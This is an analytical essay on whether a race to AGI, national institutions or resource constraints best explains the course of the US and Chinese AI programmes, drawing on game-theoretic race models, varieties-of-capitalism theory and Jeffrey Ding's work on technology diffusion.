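# Institutions or the race to AGI: what explains the course of national AI programmes

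## The two explanations and how to tell them apart

The United States and China have the world's two leading programmes in artificial intelligence (AI), but their governments describe the programmes' aims differently. The Trump administration opened the White House's *AI Action Plan* of July 2025 by declaring the country to be "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". A month later, China's cabinet, the State Council, set targets for use in *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025): smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) should pass 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports the 2030 target as 90% of the economy, but it covers only devices and agents. The contrast between the two governments is partly one of emphasis, since the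 Chinese document also includes plans for very large computing clusters and better chips, and the US government has also issued orders on AI education and exports.

Analysts explain the difference in two main ways. The race explanation is that national programmes develop as they do mainly because each country is trying to reach human-level AI before a rival. The institutional explanation is that their course depends mainly on each country's lasting rules and organisations, and that talk of a race hides this. A third explanation is based on the resources each country has or lacks, such as advanced chips, capital, energy and factories.

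### Terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) sets a higher bar: AGI must match the most competent humans, and superintelligence lies far beyond that. The Chinese term, 通用人工智能, is ambiguous because its first word, *tongyong*, can also mean general-purpose. Nicholas Bequelin, a China specialist at Yale, writes in *Shooting the Suns*, published in The Ideas Letter, that the word simply suggests something in wide use. A Chinese official who endorses 通用人工智能 may mean a human-level machine or just a versatile one, and scholars dispute whether Beijing seeks AGI at all.

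A national AI programme is everything a country's government, firms and research bodies do to develop and use AI, whether or not anyone coordinates it. Its trajectory is its course over many years, which consists of four outcomes: how fast the country advances at the frontier (the most capable models at a given time), what kinds of AI system it builds, how widely people use them, and who controls them. An explanation that works for one of these outcomes may not work for another.

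Institutions are the lasting rules and organisations that shape what firms, officials and researchers find worth doing, including capital markets, government purchasing, regulation and career rules for officials. Political economy is the way a country's state, firms, finance and workers depend on one another. The HBS AI Institute's *The AI Race Goes Global* gives an example from a working paper by the Harvard researchers Hao Chen and Meg Rithmire. The city government of Liuzhou invested 200 million RMB in UBTECH, a Shenzhen robot maker, to bring it into the local car industry's supply chain. UBTECH's Liuzhou plant reportedly built its first Walker S2 robot in June 2025 and its thousandth that December. Chen and Rithmire call the wider arrangement an "investor-state", in which more than 2,000 government funds buy stakes in favoured industries and local officials turn central targets into local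 ones. In the United States, most of this investment comes from private investors. Richard Gray and Michael Gary, writing in CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, describe capital markets in which a company such as OpenAI can reach a high valuation on limited revenue.

### The argument from the missing race

The institutional explanation often arrives as a rebuttal. Its supporters argue that there is no race, and then offer institutions as what remains. In steps, the argument runs:

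1. A race needs competitors who want the same thing, and a finish line where arriving first counts.
2. The American and Chinese programmes have different goals.
3. AI development has no clear finish line.
4. So a race cannot explain the course of the two programmes.
5. So their differences must come from how each country organises its state and economy.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) states the first premise almost as a definition: "A race needs at least two competitors trying to win." Alvin Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* addresses the second by contrasting an American sprint towards AGI and superintelligence with Chinese work on AI for industry.

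The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) make the fullest case for the third in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*. They write that the space race had a definite goal, landing on the Moon, whereas military AI is a continuing accumulation of capabilities. A country could win permanently only by using a temporary lead to disable its rival for good, whether by conquering it, destroying its ability to do AI research or threatening it with annihilation. Leads are short because knowledge spreads. When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it disclosed little about its methods, but the release proved that the approach worked. Four months later the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek released its own reasoning model. Arbel and Tokson concede that some leads have lasted for decades, in stealth aircraft and in the most advanced chip-making machines, which they attribute to factories and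 tacit skill that nobody can copy from a paper.

Recursive self-improvement is the main threat to this premise. If each AI system speeds up the research that produces the next, a lead of a few months could widen before anyone copied it. Arbel and Tokson answer that technologies usually show diminishing returns, that known gains from scale are log-linear (each equal gain in performance requires multiplying the resources used), and that hardware and electricity will limit progress. If so, a rival would catch up soon after its own systems began to improve themselves. This makes a runaway lead less likely but doesn't rule it out, because the log-linear pattern comes from adding resources to existing methods, and recursive self-improvement would change the methods too.

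A short lead might also be enough. One writer for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, doubts that a decisive advantage exists but makes an exception for one that takes effect immediately. Mike Froman, in an article for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), asks what could happen in six months to put the winner in a different category. This question matters because Graylin puts the American lead at two to three months and VandeHei puts it at about half a year. Premise 3 is therefore a judgement about speed, and a reasonable person could reject it.

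Step 4 also has a gap. The first three premises exclude only a race with a finish line, and arms races don't have one. Two states can each build weapons for decades because the other does, and the rivalry still explains their arsenals.

But the last step is the weakest. Refuting the race leaves at least two possible explanations for countries' different goals, their institutions and their resources. An engineer who cannot buy enough advanced chips has good reason to build small, cheap models under any political system. VandeHei connects China's interest in robots with a population that has shrunk four years in a row, and lists inferior chips among the weaknesses behind its strategy. Kyle Chan, in Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, attributes the Chinese emphasis to "both industry constraints and Beijing's policy focus". Even Bequelin, who traces China's path to its history and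 form of government, notes that its developers have less computing power, smaller capital markets and poorer customers than their American peers.

The institutional explanation is stronger when its supporters show a mechanism instead of arguing by elimination. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) describes a general mechanism, drawn from comparative theories of capitalism, in which institutions alter incentives, enforcement and what the public will accept, so countries deploy the same technology at different speeds and in different ways. Chen gives a specific case in the Rajawali Foundation Institute for Asia's *Q&A with Hao Chen*. China's leading AI cities depend on migrant workers, most of whom lack local household registration, or *hukou*, and public services are tied to it. City officials therefore have, in theory, no formal political responsibility for the people whom AI may put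 out of work. Chen thinks this helps explain why job losses hardly figure in their plans, an omission that a shortage of chips would not produce.

### What people mean by a race

In its strongest form, the race explanation applies even if neither country wants to dominate the other. If AGI might give one country a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let it dominate all rivals, each government has to consider what happens if the other gets there first. Even a small probability of permanent subordination can outweigh the cost of a large programme. Each side's precautions then look like threats to the other, which scholars of international relations call a security dilemma. Rendall and colleagues, who oppose racing, quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind seemed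 unacceptable.

Some official statements fit the race explanation. In 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) recounts that Xi Jinping told a study session in 2018 to occupy the "high ground" in core AI technologies. Xi's order is weaker evidence than the commission's recommendation, since a country can want the high ground in a technology without wanting AGI.

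"Race" covers at least three different causal claims, and much of the disagreement comes from mixing them up.

The race explanation is that governments respond to each other's moves. Bequelin describes Chinese leaders ordering high-tech military modernisation after watching American forces in the 1991 Gulf War, and Chen told the Rajawali Foundation Institute for Asia that American export controls on chips created a "sense of urgency" in China. To support this explanation, a historian needs dated moves and dated responses. The American record is mixed, since Rendall and colleagues point out that Washington has repeatedly loosened its chip controls.

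Another version of the race explanation is that people may act on a belief in a race whether or not one exists. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, three ideas took hold among US policymakers after the release of ChatGPT: AGI was near, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever had it first would dominate. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, holds that "US-associated actors" built and promoted almost all of the story of China racing to superintelligence. Even if he is right, the belief can still loosen regulation and direct money in Washington, and Beijing may respond to what Washington does. Arbel and Tokson borrow the word "hyperstition" for a belief that comes true through the actions it inspires. Evidence that China was not racing at the start therefore does not count against this version.

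The remaining claim is that any programme able to pursue AGI will end up doing so, with or without a foreign rival, because the technology is so valuable. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* hints at this when it observes that the actual AGI race is mostly among American companies. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) finds Chinese laboratory leaders talking openly about recursive self-improvement, and has the impression that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously, though not superintelligence.

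### Constraint as a third candidate

The constraint explanation is that programmes differ because their inputs differ. Y. Tony Yang, a professor at George Washington University, describes the United States and China as two large economies allocating "scarce resources under different constraints". American developers can get the best chips and plenty of capital but have to wait for electricity. Chinese developers have the opposite problem. VandeHei cites an estimate by the energy research group BloombergNEF that China will add almost six times as much generating capacity as the United States over five years.

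But constraints have causes of their own. A shortage may be the immediate cause of a design decision, while a rival or an institution caused the shortage. American officials imposed part of China's chip shortage, so rivalry is one of its causes. Part of it is also Beijing's choice. Graylin reports that after Washington allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 chip, Chinese firms still needed their own government's approval to buy it, and that recent remarks by the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, suggested none had yet been sold. Decades of state investment also helped make electricity cheap.

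### What each explanation predicts

The three explanations are easiest to tell apart over time. Racing should push the programmes towards the same goal and the same methods. Institutional differences should last even after both countries have the same inputs. Differences due to constraint should fade when the shortage ends.

| Outcome | If racing explains it | If institutions explain it | If constraints explain it |
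|---|---|---|---|
| Pace at the frontier | Both countries speed up when the rival draws closer | Pace follows each country's finance and research system, even with equal chips | The gap follows computing power and closes as supply improves |
| Kind of technology | Both build the same large, general models | Each keeps building what its investors and officials reward | Scarce chips lead to small, efficient models, and plentiful chips to large ones |
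| Use | Both favour uses that help them win, such as research and defence | Use spreads where officials and firms gain from spreading it | Use spreads where labour is short or AI is cheap to run |
| Control | Both governments tighten their hold on laboratories, and secrecy grows | Control follows older ties between state and business | Suppliers of the scarce input gain leverage |

Convergence is weaker evidence for racing than it looks. If knowledge leaks as fast as Arbel and Tokson believe, laboratories will use similar methods because they read and copy one another. Convergence on the goal of AGI would be stronger evidence, though it would still not show whether each country wanted to beat the other or wanted AGI for its own benefits. Bequelin argues that state and commercial surveillance are merging in both countries, and that the difference between the two countries is becoming one of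 degree. That goes against a simple institutional forecast for control, but it has little to do with an AGI race. A full AGI race ought to produce the kind of secrecy and technology controls seen in the nuclear arms race, which Rendall and colleagues do not yet see.

Stated aims can mislead too. China's leaders emphasise diffusion, the spread of a technology through the economy, but CSIS found that surveys of AI adoption contradict each other on which country is ahead. A difference in stated strategy therefore doesn't establish that there is a difference in outcomes to explain.

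### What "decisive" would mean

Chen suggests that the decisive contest may be over "which political economy can more rapidly diffuse AI". This is a claim about who will benefit most, and it could be true even if rivalry started both programmes. Chen also calls frontier breakthroughs arguably the most important upstream variable, and sees no contradiction between AGI and diffusion. Lu's *A Comparative Study of the Divergent Paths to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) comes closer to a claim about causes, but it lists national institutions, stage of development and strategic goals without ranking them.

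Ranking the explanations requires comparing counterfactuals for one outcome over a set period, such as the next ten years. In the first, the rival disappears while the country's institutions and resources stay the same. In the second, the rival remains but the country has different institutions. Whichever change affects the outcome more is the more decisive variable for that outcome. A third counterfactual, in which only the resource shortage ends, tests how much constraint matters.

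If the American programme had no Chinese rival, the pace at the frontier might fall only a little, provided the companies are mainly racing each other. Regulation could change much more, since opponents of AI rules would lose one of their favourite arguments. The claim about the prize fails the test of removing the rival as a race explanation, because the programmes would converge on AGI with or without one.

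The reverse experiment is harder to run cleanly because, without the United States, China's developers would lose a source of chips, published methods and capital as well as a competitor. On capital, CSIS cites a count of 286 Chinese companies listed on American exchanges. A fair test would remove the rivalry but leave China's developers with access to these American resources.

In the institutional swap, Liuzhou's officials get an American city's budget and career rules but keep their car factories and ageing workforce. They would probably not put 200 million RMB into a maker of humanoid robots. Yet the investment may also have depended on a national campaign that American pressure made more urgent. If it needed both the institutions and the pressure, removing either would stop it, and each would seem to explain all of it. Causes that work together in this way can't be assigned percentage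 shares, but their importance can be compared across outcomes. A rival may matter most for regulation in Washington, while institutions matter most for robots in Liuzhou.

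## What theories of racing and of institutions predict

The race explanation draws on international relations and on game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. The institutional explanation draws on comparative political economy and the economics of innovation. Race models predict how much danger rivals will accept to win, while theories of institutions predict what firms will find worth building. Because the theories mostly deal with different outcomes, they are less opposed than the public argument suggests.

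### A race in which caution costs speed

In *Racing to the precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled a contest to build the first powerful AI:

1. Each of n teams has a capability, c, which chance sets anywhere between 0 and µ with equal probability.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions).
3. A team's score is c − s, so precautions hold it back. The team with the highest score builds the first AI.
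4. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Only the winner's precautions count.
5. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works.

The letter e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who succeeds, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The ceiling µ measures how much skill matters compared with skipping precautions. Dropping every precaution adds only one point to a team's score, so doing so seldom changes which team wins when µ is large.

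Armstrong and colleagues then looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own. The equilibrium depends on what the teams know. Suppose nobody knows any team's capability, even their own, which they thought was close to the position of AI researchers in 2013. If a team lowers s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s − s(1 − e) = se, so the expected gain is εse/µ. The expected loss is ε/n, because the team already had a 1/n chance of winning and its AI would now be more dangerous. The gain equals the loss at s = µ/(en). If µ/(en) is greater than 1, the equilibrium is at s = 1.

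If two teams each know only their own capability, each chooses s = c/(1 + e). If both capabilities are public, the leader chooses s = ∆/e, where ∆ is the gap between the two capabilities. In both cases, s is again capped at 1.

Suppose µ = 1 and two teams, A and B, have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, which both teams know. At e = 1, A chooses a safety level of 0.2, which gives it a score of 0.6. B can match that only by abandoning all precautions, which would make disaster certain, so it has nothing to gain. A wins, with an 80% chance of disaster. At e = 0.5, A can choose a safety level of 0.4, for a score of 0.4. To beat that, B would have to cut its own safety below 0.2, so its expected payoff from winning would be less than the 0.2 (0.5 × 0.4) it gets by losing to A.

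| What the two teams know | Chance of disaster at e = 1 | Chance of disaster at e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 60% | 47% |
| Both capabilities | 80% | 60% |

A wins all six of these races. Enmity and information change how dangerous the winning AI is, but they don't change who builds it.

Public knowledge does the most harm here partly because A and B are closer in capability than most pairs. Averaged over all possible pairs at e = 0.5, the risk is 42% when both capabilities are public and 56% when each team knows only its own. Adding competitors usually increases the risk. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and e = 1, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 50% to 80%.

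The model makes strong assumptions about teams' goals and beliefs. Every team wants the same prize, and none can stay out of the race or build something else. All of them know µ and e and agree on how precautions affect the risk. Because the model assumes a shared goal, it can't be evidence that the United States and China have one. It also has no timescale, so it doesn't predict how quickly anyone reaches AGI. It predicts how cautious teams will be, which bears more on regulation and control than on the kinds of AI a country builds.

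### Whether rivals have to race

Later models relax some of these assumptions. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. A higher score makes victory more likely but not certain, and a parameter m, called decisiveness, sets how much more likely. If two states have scores k₁ and k₂, state 1 wins with probability exp(mk₁) / (exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)). A lead of 0.2 then gives a 73% chance of winning at m = 5 and a 98% chance at m = 20. When m is low, a state gains little by dropping its precautions, so it keeps them. In the simulated case, public knowledge of capabilities was more dangerous than private knowledge only when m was above about 6. A government convinced that more computing power reliably produces AGI thus has more reason to be reckless than one that expects the outcome to depend on luck.

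Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, let two states either pause or race towards superintelligence, with racing set at a 15% risk of catastrophe. They also allowed a catastrophe to be far worse than losing to the rival. Four outcomes are possible:

- Both states fear losing control so much that each pauses whatever the other does.
- Both fear a rival's lead more than they fear catastrophe, so both race. This is most likely when they are nearly level.
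- Both would prefer a joint pause, but each worries that the other will break it.
- The leader pauses while the state behind gambles on overtaking it.

Only one of these is a forced race. Which one applies depends on the gap in capability, the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control and uncertainty about whether superintelligence can be built.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, studied two companies that can change speed at any time, and they think their results might also apply to the United States and China. In their model, safety research advances at a fixed rate, and a disaster is possible whenever the leading company is ahead of it. Suppose two companies are level, their profits grow by 4% a year if both race, and safety advances at half of racing speed. Keeping pace with safety then lowers each company's profit growth by two percentage points.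 If the risk from being ahead of safety is constant, pacing forever is worth more to both than racing forever once that risk exceeds 2% a year. Racing can still be an equilibrium above that level, because a company that slows down alone loses ground to its rival. Only racing is an equilibrium when the risk is low, and only pacing is when it is high. At levels in between, both are equilibria, and the payoffs don't determine which one occurs.

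Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing becomes harder to sustain if companies can hide new capabilities for a time, so transparency helps. This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, but the results differ because of timing. In the 2013 model, each team chooses once, so it mainly uses what it knows about its rivals to decide how much safety to give up. When companies can keep responding, a company that sees a rival speed up can do the same, which makes cheating on a pause less attractive.

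*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "suicide region" in which players race although they expect a net loss, because being first is less bad than being second. A voluntary pause does little there because it doesn't change the payoffs. The paper treats the United States and China as already accelerating towards AGI, which is disputed.

### The case for racing and the pressure to copy

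A government needs further beliefs before any of these models applies to it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, listed four assumptions behind the case for racing:

- Building AGI soon is technically feasible.
- Whoever controls AGI while competitors don't gets a decisive strategic advantage.
- A country's security and prosperity depend heavily on who gets that advantage.
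- Some other country is racing to AGI or probably will.

The second assumption provides the finish line that Arbel and Tokson say is missing. An official who rejected this assumption might still fund large models in the hope of economic growth or better weapons, but wouldn't be racing to AGI in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's sense.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present the racing view as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would do better if neither defected. Each country gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. They then lower the payoff from a mutual race to 1, because of its dangers, and the payoff from racing alone to 3, because a lead may not bring domination. With these payoffs, a country whose rival holds back gets 3 whether or not it races.

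But racing is still never worse than restraint on these revised numbers. Against a rival who races, racing gives 1 and restraint gives 0. The argument against racing therefore depends on the further claim that a country's restraint makes its rival less likely to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make this claim and suggest strengthening the effect through deterrence and enforceable agreements. The table can't test the claim because it treats the two choices as independent.

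Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979) gives the classic argument for expecting rivals to become alike. He reasoned that no higher authority protects states, so each must look after itself, and those that keep to inferior methods suffer. States therefore copy the most successful among them. His example was the Prussian military staff system, which the major continental powers and Japan imitated after Prussia defeated Austria in 1866 and France in 1870–71. Britain and the United States didn't, which Waltz took as a sign that they were outside the immediate competition.

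Waltz argued that states copy what they have seen succeed. This gives a reason to expect the American and Chinese programmes to converge, but not necessarily on AGI. Chinese leaders would want large general models if these appeared to make America strong, and Americans would want factories full of robots if China's won markets or supplied armies better. Waltz gave no timetable for this tendency, so ten years of difference wouldn't refute him. A state may also want to copy its rival but lack the chips to do it.

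### How institutions could steer invention

The political economists Hall and Soskice begin their analysis in *An Introduction to Varieties of Capitalism* (2001) with the firm, which has to settle wages, find trained workers, raise money, deal with suppliers and get its staff to cooperate. In a liberal market economy, such as the United States, firms handle these problems mainly through competitive markets and orders from management. In a coordinated market economy, such as Germany, they depend more on lasting relationships with banks, unions, business associations and one another.

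Different institutional arrangements make different kinds of innovation easier. Radical innovation creates entirely new goods or makes major changes to products and production. It is easier where companies can hire specialists quickly and dismiss them if a project fails, where venture capital backs untested ideas, and where firms can acquire a new technology by buying the company that owns it. Incremental innovation makes continuous small improvements to existing products and processes. It needs workers who know their industry well and feel secure enough to suggest changes that might alter their own jobs. Long-term employment, worker representation and patient investors encourage this, but they also make it hard to reorganise a company around something new.

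As evidence, Hall and Soskice compared German and American patents in 30 technology classes for 1983–84 and 1993–94. For each class, they subtracted its share of patents worldwide from its share of the country's patents. German firms specialised in fields such as mechanical engineering and transport, where progress is mostly incremental, and the American pattern was almost the exact reverse. This fits the theory, but two countries can differ in many other ways. Mark Zachary Taylor's later statistical test on more countries challenged the result.

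Applied to AI, the theory suggests that new laboratories developing general models should flourish in America, while German companies should be better at improving machines they already make. It is less useful for China, because Hall and Soskice built it for developed democracies and treated its two types of economy as the ends of a spectrum. Their account of France is more relevant, since many top French managers began in public service, have close ties to the state and look to it for help. An analyst of China would have to show how its firms solve the same problems, as Chen and Rithmire do for finance with the "investor-state". Radical and incremental innovation are also harder to tell apart in AI, because a much larger model can be a radically new product even if its developers mostly scaled up and refined existing methods.

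Another group of theories concerns national innovation systems, a term the economist Christopher Freeman made well known with a 1987 study of Japan. He used it for the network of public and private organisations that create, import, adapt and spread new technology. The network includes universities, public laboratories, company research departments and funding agencies. Hall and Soskice observe that most of this literature looks for absolute advantages, which would help any economy. Their own theory, varieties of capitalism, is about comparative advantage, or what a country does best given its institutions. Theories of innovation systems therefore bear mainly on a programme's pace at the frontier, and varieties of capitalism on the kind of technology it produces. The closest match for how widely people use AI is Jeffrey Ding's diffusion theory, which focuses on how well a country spreads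 a general-purpose technology.

The theory of directed technical change, which the economist Daron Acemoglu developed around 2000, explains more exactly how inventors choose research projects. They work on what they expect to earn the most from. A bigger market makes research more profitable because its cost is spread over more sales. A scarce input is expensive, so finding ways to use less of it is also profitable. Market size tends to matter more where users can easily replace one input with another, and scarcity where they can't.

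To see how state demand affects a firm's choice of product, suppose a firm can develop either an office assistant or a system that inspects factory parts. Each project costs 30 million yuan and has a 60% chance of working, and the firm keeps 40% of sales as profit before research costs.

- The assistant would sell 200 million yuan's worth. Its expected profit is 0.6 × 0.4 × 200 − 30, or 18 million.
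- The inspection system would sell 150 million yuan's worth, for an expected profit of 6 million. The firm chooses the assistant.
- A city government then promises to buy another 100 million yuan's worth of inspection systems if they work. Expected profit on that project rises to 30 million, and the firm switches.

Any order above 50 million yuan would have been enough to cause the switch. A temporary policy can also produce a lasting specialisation. If experience and data from the first inspection system cut the research cost of the next one to 15 million yuan, its expected profit is 21 million even with no government purchases, which is still more than the assistant's. Economists have measured effects of this kind in the Chinese state's purchases of AI.

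According to *From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025), Acemoglu thinks AI developers have put too much effort into replacing workers and too little into helping them do more. Early decisions about regulation and corporate use may have lasting effects on who benefits from AI.

In the theory of directed technical change, shortages or a race can shape inventors' incentives, as institutions can. A shortage of advanced chips raises the reward for methods that need fewer of them, which fits the constraint explanation. A race can affect incentives through military demand, because an army that wants to match a foreign rival is also a large customer.

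### Institutions inside a race

Race models take many of their inputs as given. In the 2013 model, for example, capability is drawn at random and enmity is a fixed number. In real countries, institutions help to determine both, along with many of the other inputs.

| Term in a race model | Institutions that could help set it |
|---|---|
| Enmity | Treaties, trade ties, agreements to share benefits |
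| Knowledge of rivals | Publication habits, secrecy laws, inspections |
| Capability | Universities, capital markets, public budgets |
| Cost of a disaster to those in charge | Elections, courts, a free press |
| Weight given to future profits | How long investors and officials can wait for results |
| Number of teams | Competition law, state-led mergers |

Some theorists have put institutions into their models. Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that democracies are more averse to disasters than autocracies are. In their model, races are therefore more dangerous when autocracies take part, and a democracy takes fewer precautions when racing an autocracy than when racing another democracy. The assumption comes from research on how democracies avoid military casualties, so applying it to AI laboratories is a guess. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) adds to the Armstrong model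 a windfall clause, which is an advance commitment to share very large profits from AI. This gives the loser more, which in the model amounts to lower enmity.

Lower enmity can change behaviour sharply. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of races between states to develop risky technology, a country that is behind holds back the technology until it catches up, provided that enmity is only moderate or the country isn't very capable.

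In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies that care less about distant profits are more likely to race. Investors who want quick returns could therefore push companies to race even without a foreign rival. Hall and Soskice associate liberal market economies with pressure for current profits, but American investors have valued OpenAI highly despite its limited revenue. Knowing that a country has a liberal market economy is therefore not enough to tell how patient its AI companies can be.

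A policy can change both the leader's advantage and the level of enmity. Suppose capabilities are public, the leader's advantage is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, so the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. If export controls raised the advantage to 0.3, the leader could raise safety to 0.6. But if the controls also raised enmity to 0.75, safety would stay at 0.4. Whether chip controls make a race safer depends on the size of these two effects.

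Races can also change institutions. In Waltz's own example, rivalry led other powers to copy the Prussian staff system, which was a way of organising officers. Emery-Xu and colleagues recount that American physicists, who had habitually published their results, began to conceal those on nuclear fission around 1940, once a bomb seemed more achievable. An AI race could bring secrecy laws, new funding agencies or government control of laboratories, and some of these could outlast the rivalry that produced them.

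Harré describes two definitions of institutions that the economist Masahiko Aoki tried to reconcile. One treats them as the rules of a game, and the other as a stable outcome of people playing it. Under the first definition, a country's institutions exist before the race and shape it. Under the second, a long rivalry can become part of a country's institutions as officials build careers and budgets around it. An analyst who treats institutions and the race as competing explanations has mostly assumed the first definition.

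Theory can't supply the values of these terms, and different values often lead to the same behaviour. Lower enmity and a greater fear of disaster both make a country more careful, so greater care alone doesn't show which one changed. In Fudenberg and Koh's middle range, two pairs of companies with identical payoffs could behave in opposite ways because one pair expected restraint and the other didn't.

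The same problem arises on a smaller scale with the inspection-system firm, which switches products regardless of whether the city placed its order to help a local official's career, make up for a shortage of workers or keep up with American factories.

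## Evidence from earlier technologies: industrial revolutions, weapons and nuclear power

Historians can sometimes separate causes that theory does not, because they know who moved first and whether a difference between two countries continued after the shortage that caused it had ended. Three political scientists have studied questions close to the one about AI. Jeffrey Ding asked why some great powers gained more than others from industrial revolutions, Matthew Evangelista asked why the United States and the Soviet Union built new weapons, and Jacques Hymans asked why some countries that wanted an atomic bomb failed to make one. Civil nuclear power is also a useful case because five countries began with the same physics and built different reactors.

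### Who gained from industrial revolutions

Ding told ECIPE (2025), a Brussels think tank, that he had looked to past industrial revolutions for lessons about AI and found evidence against the standard account, which he calls the leading-sector theory. Under this theory, a country rises by dominating the fast-growing new industries of its time, such as cotton textiles or chemicals, and earning monopoly-like profits from them. The country should therefore invent early and guard its inventions. A review published by the IMF (2024) credits historians such as Paul Kennedy with popularizing the theory.

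Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that the largest gains come from general-purpose technologies and go to the country that spreads them most widely. These technologies keep improving, have uses in most sectors and depend on complementary inventions. Electricity is the standard example. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with electric power gained little while a central system of shafts and belts still drove their machines. Ding explained in an interview with Schneider, *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, that the large savings came after owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory floor.

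Leading-sector theory predicts rapid gains in a few industries soon after an invention, while Ding predicts productivity gains across the whole economy, often four or five decades later. He said in the China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding* that a country that adopts a general-purpose technology well can gain far more than one that dominates a single industry, because nearly every sector can adopt it.

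Each sector has to adapt the technology to its own machines and products, which is too much work for a few brilliant inventors. Ding therefore gives most weight to what he calls skill infrastructure, the education and training that widen a country's base of ordinary engineers. Examples include evening lectures at mechanics' institutes in industrial Britain and, by the late twentieth century, computer science degrees.

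In each of his three main cases, Ding compares the countries on their positions in the leading industries and on how widely they had spread the general-purpose technology, then checks which comparison matches later productivity.

| Countries and period | Leading industries | General-purpose technology | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, France and the Netherlands, first industrial revolution | Cotton textiles | Iron machinery and mechanisation | Britain pulled ahead |
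| United States, Germany and Britain, about 1870–1914 | Chemicals | Interchangeable parts made with machine tools | The United States overtook Britain |
| United States and Japan, 1980s and 1990s | Consumer electronics, semiconductors | Computers | Japan nearly caught up, then stalled |

Ding attributes Britain's lead to the higher average technical literacy of its mechanics and machinists rather than to famous inventors such as James Watt. A century later, Germany excelled in chemistry, but American manufacturers were better at spreading the use of interchangeable parts, which went into sewing machines, bicycles and many other products. Ding partly credits the land-grant universities, which taught practical mechanical engineering across the country.

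Japan is the most informative case because the two theories predict opposite results. Japanese firms led in consumer electronics and important semiconductor components, so leading-sector theory predicts that Japan would overtake the United States. Instead, Japan's productivity reached about 90% of the American level and stopped catching up in the 1990s. *From Laboratory to Hegemony*, the Foundation for American Innovation's review of Ding's book, summarises his explanation that American employers used computers more widely because they could hire from a broad base of software engineers. Japan had concentrated its training in a few centres and admitted few foreign engineers. But Ding also told Schneider that fiscal and monetary policy contributed to Japan's stall, and one case isn't enough to separate the effects of those policies from those of a programmer shortage.

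Ding also considered foreign threats and varieties of capitalism as explanations, but neither easily fits the American rise. The United States had weaker neighbours than Germany did. Hall and Soskice would expect a liberal market economy to excel at radically new products, but the American advantage lay in spreading a production method. Military demand still contributed, since the US Army's armouries did much of the early work on interchangeable parts to make muskets.

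In the book roundtable *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025) mostly accepted that diffusion deserves more attention but raised several objections. Daniel Drezner argued that the theory works only in hindsight, because nobody can reliably identify a general-purpose technology in advance. Electricity is the textbook example, yet Ding's explanation of the American case depends on interchangeable parts, and an observer in 1880 would have struggled to choose between them. Ding replied that patents can help identify such technologies. One measure counts the technical fields with patents that use a technology's vocabulary.

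Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen pointed out a risk of circular reasoning. If an analyst judges training institutions to be good because diffusion followed, the institutions can't explain the diffusion. Ding conceded that he hadn't specified which arrangements work. He suggested that decentralised systems may adapt faster to new demands for skill.

Drezner also objected that Ding's theory leaves out politics. Ding answered that the benefits of diffusion are spread across many firms, while support for a leading industry has a smaller and more obvious group of winners. This bears on the institutional explanation as a whole, because governments of quite different kinds may favour leading industries even if diffusion would make their countries richer.

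David Kang thought Japan was too small to overtake the United States. He put the American population at nearly three times Japan's in the 1990s, though it was about twice. China, with four times as many people as the United States, needs only a quarter of American output per person to match its total. Ding answered that national power depends on efficiency as well as size. Japan's output per person peaked at around 85% of the American figure and its total output at 71%, whereas China, despite its much larger population, has so far reached only about 65% of the American total.

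Ding's book judged the United States "better positioned to develop the skill infrastructure suitable for AI", though people often cite him for the opposite view, that China will win by spreading AI while the United States chases AGI. In April 2025 he told Wang (2025), in *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology*, that he still thought the United States was better positioned. He thought more American institutions could train ordinary AI engineers, and that American universities and companies exchanged ideas more easily. China had a "diffusion deficit", partly because many of its companies still didn't use cloud computing. But he thought it was too early to tell how well China would adopt AI at scale.

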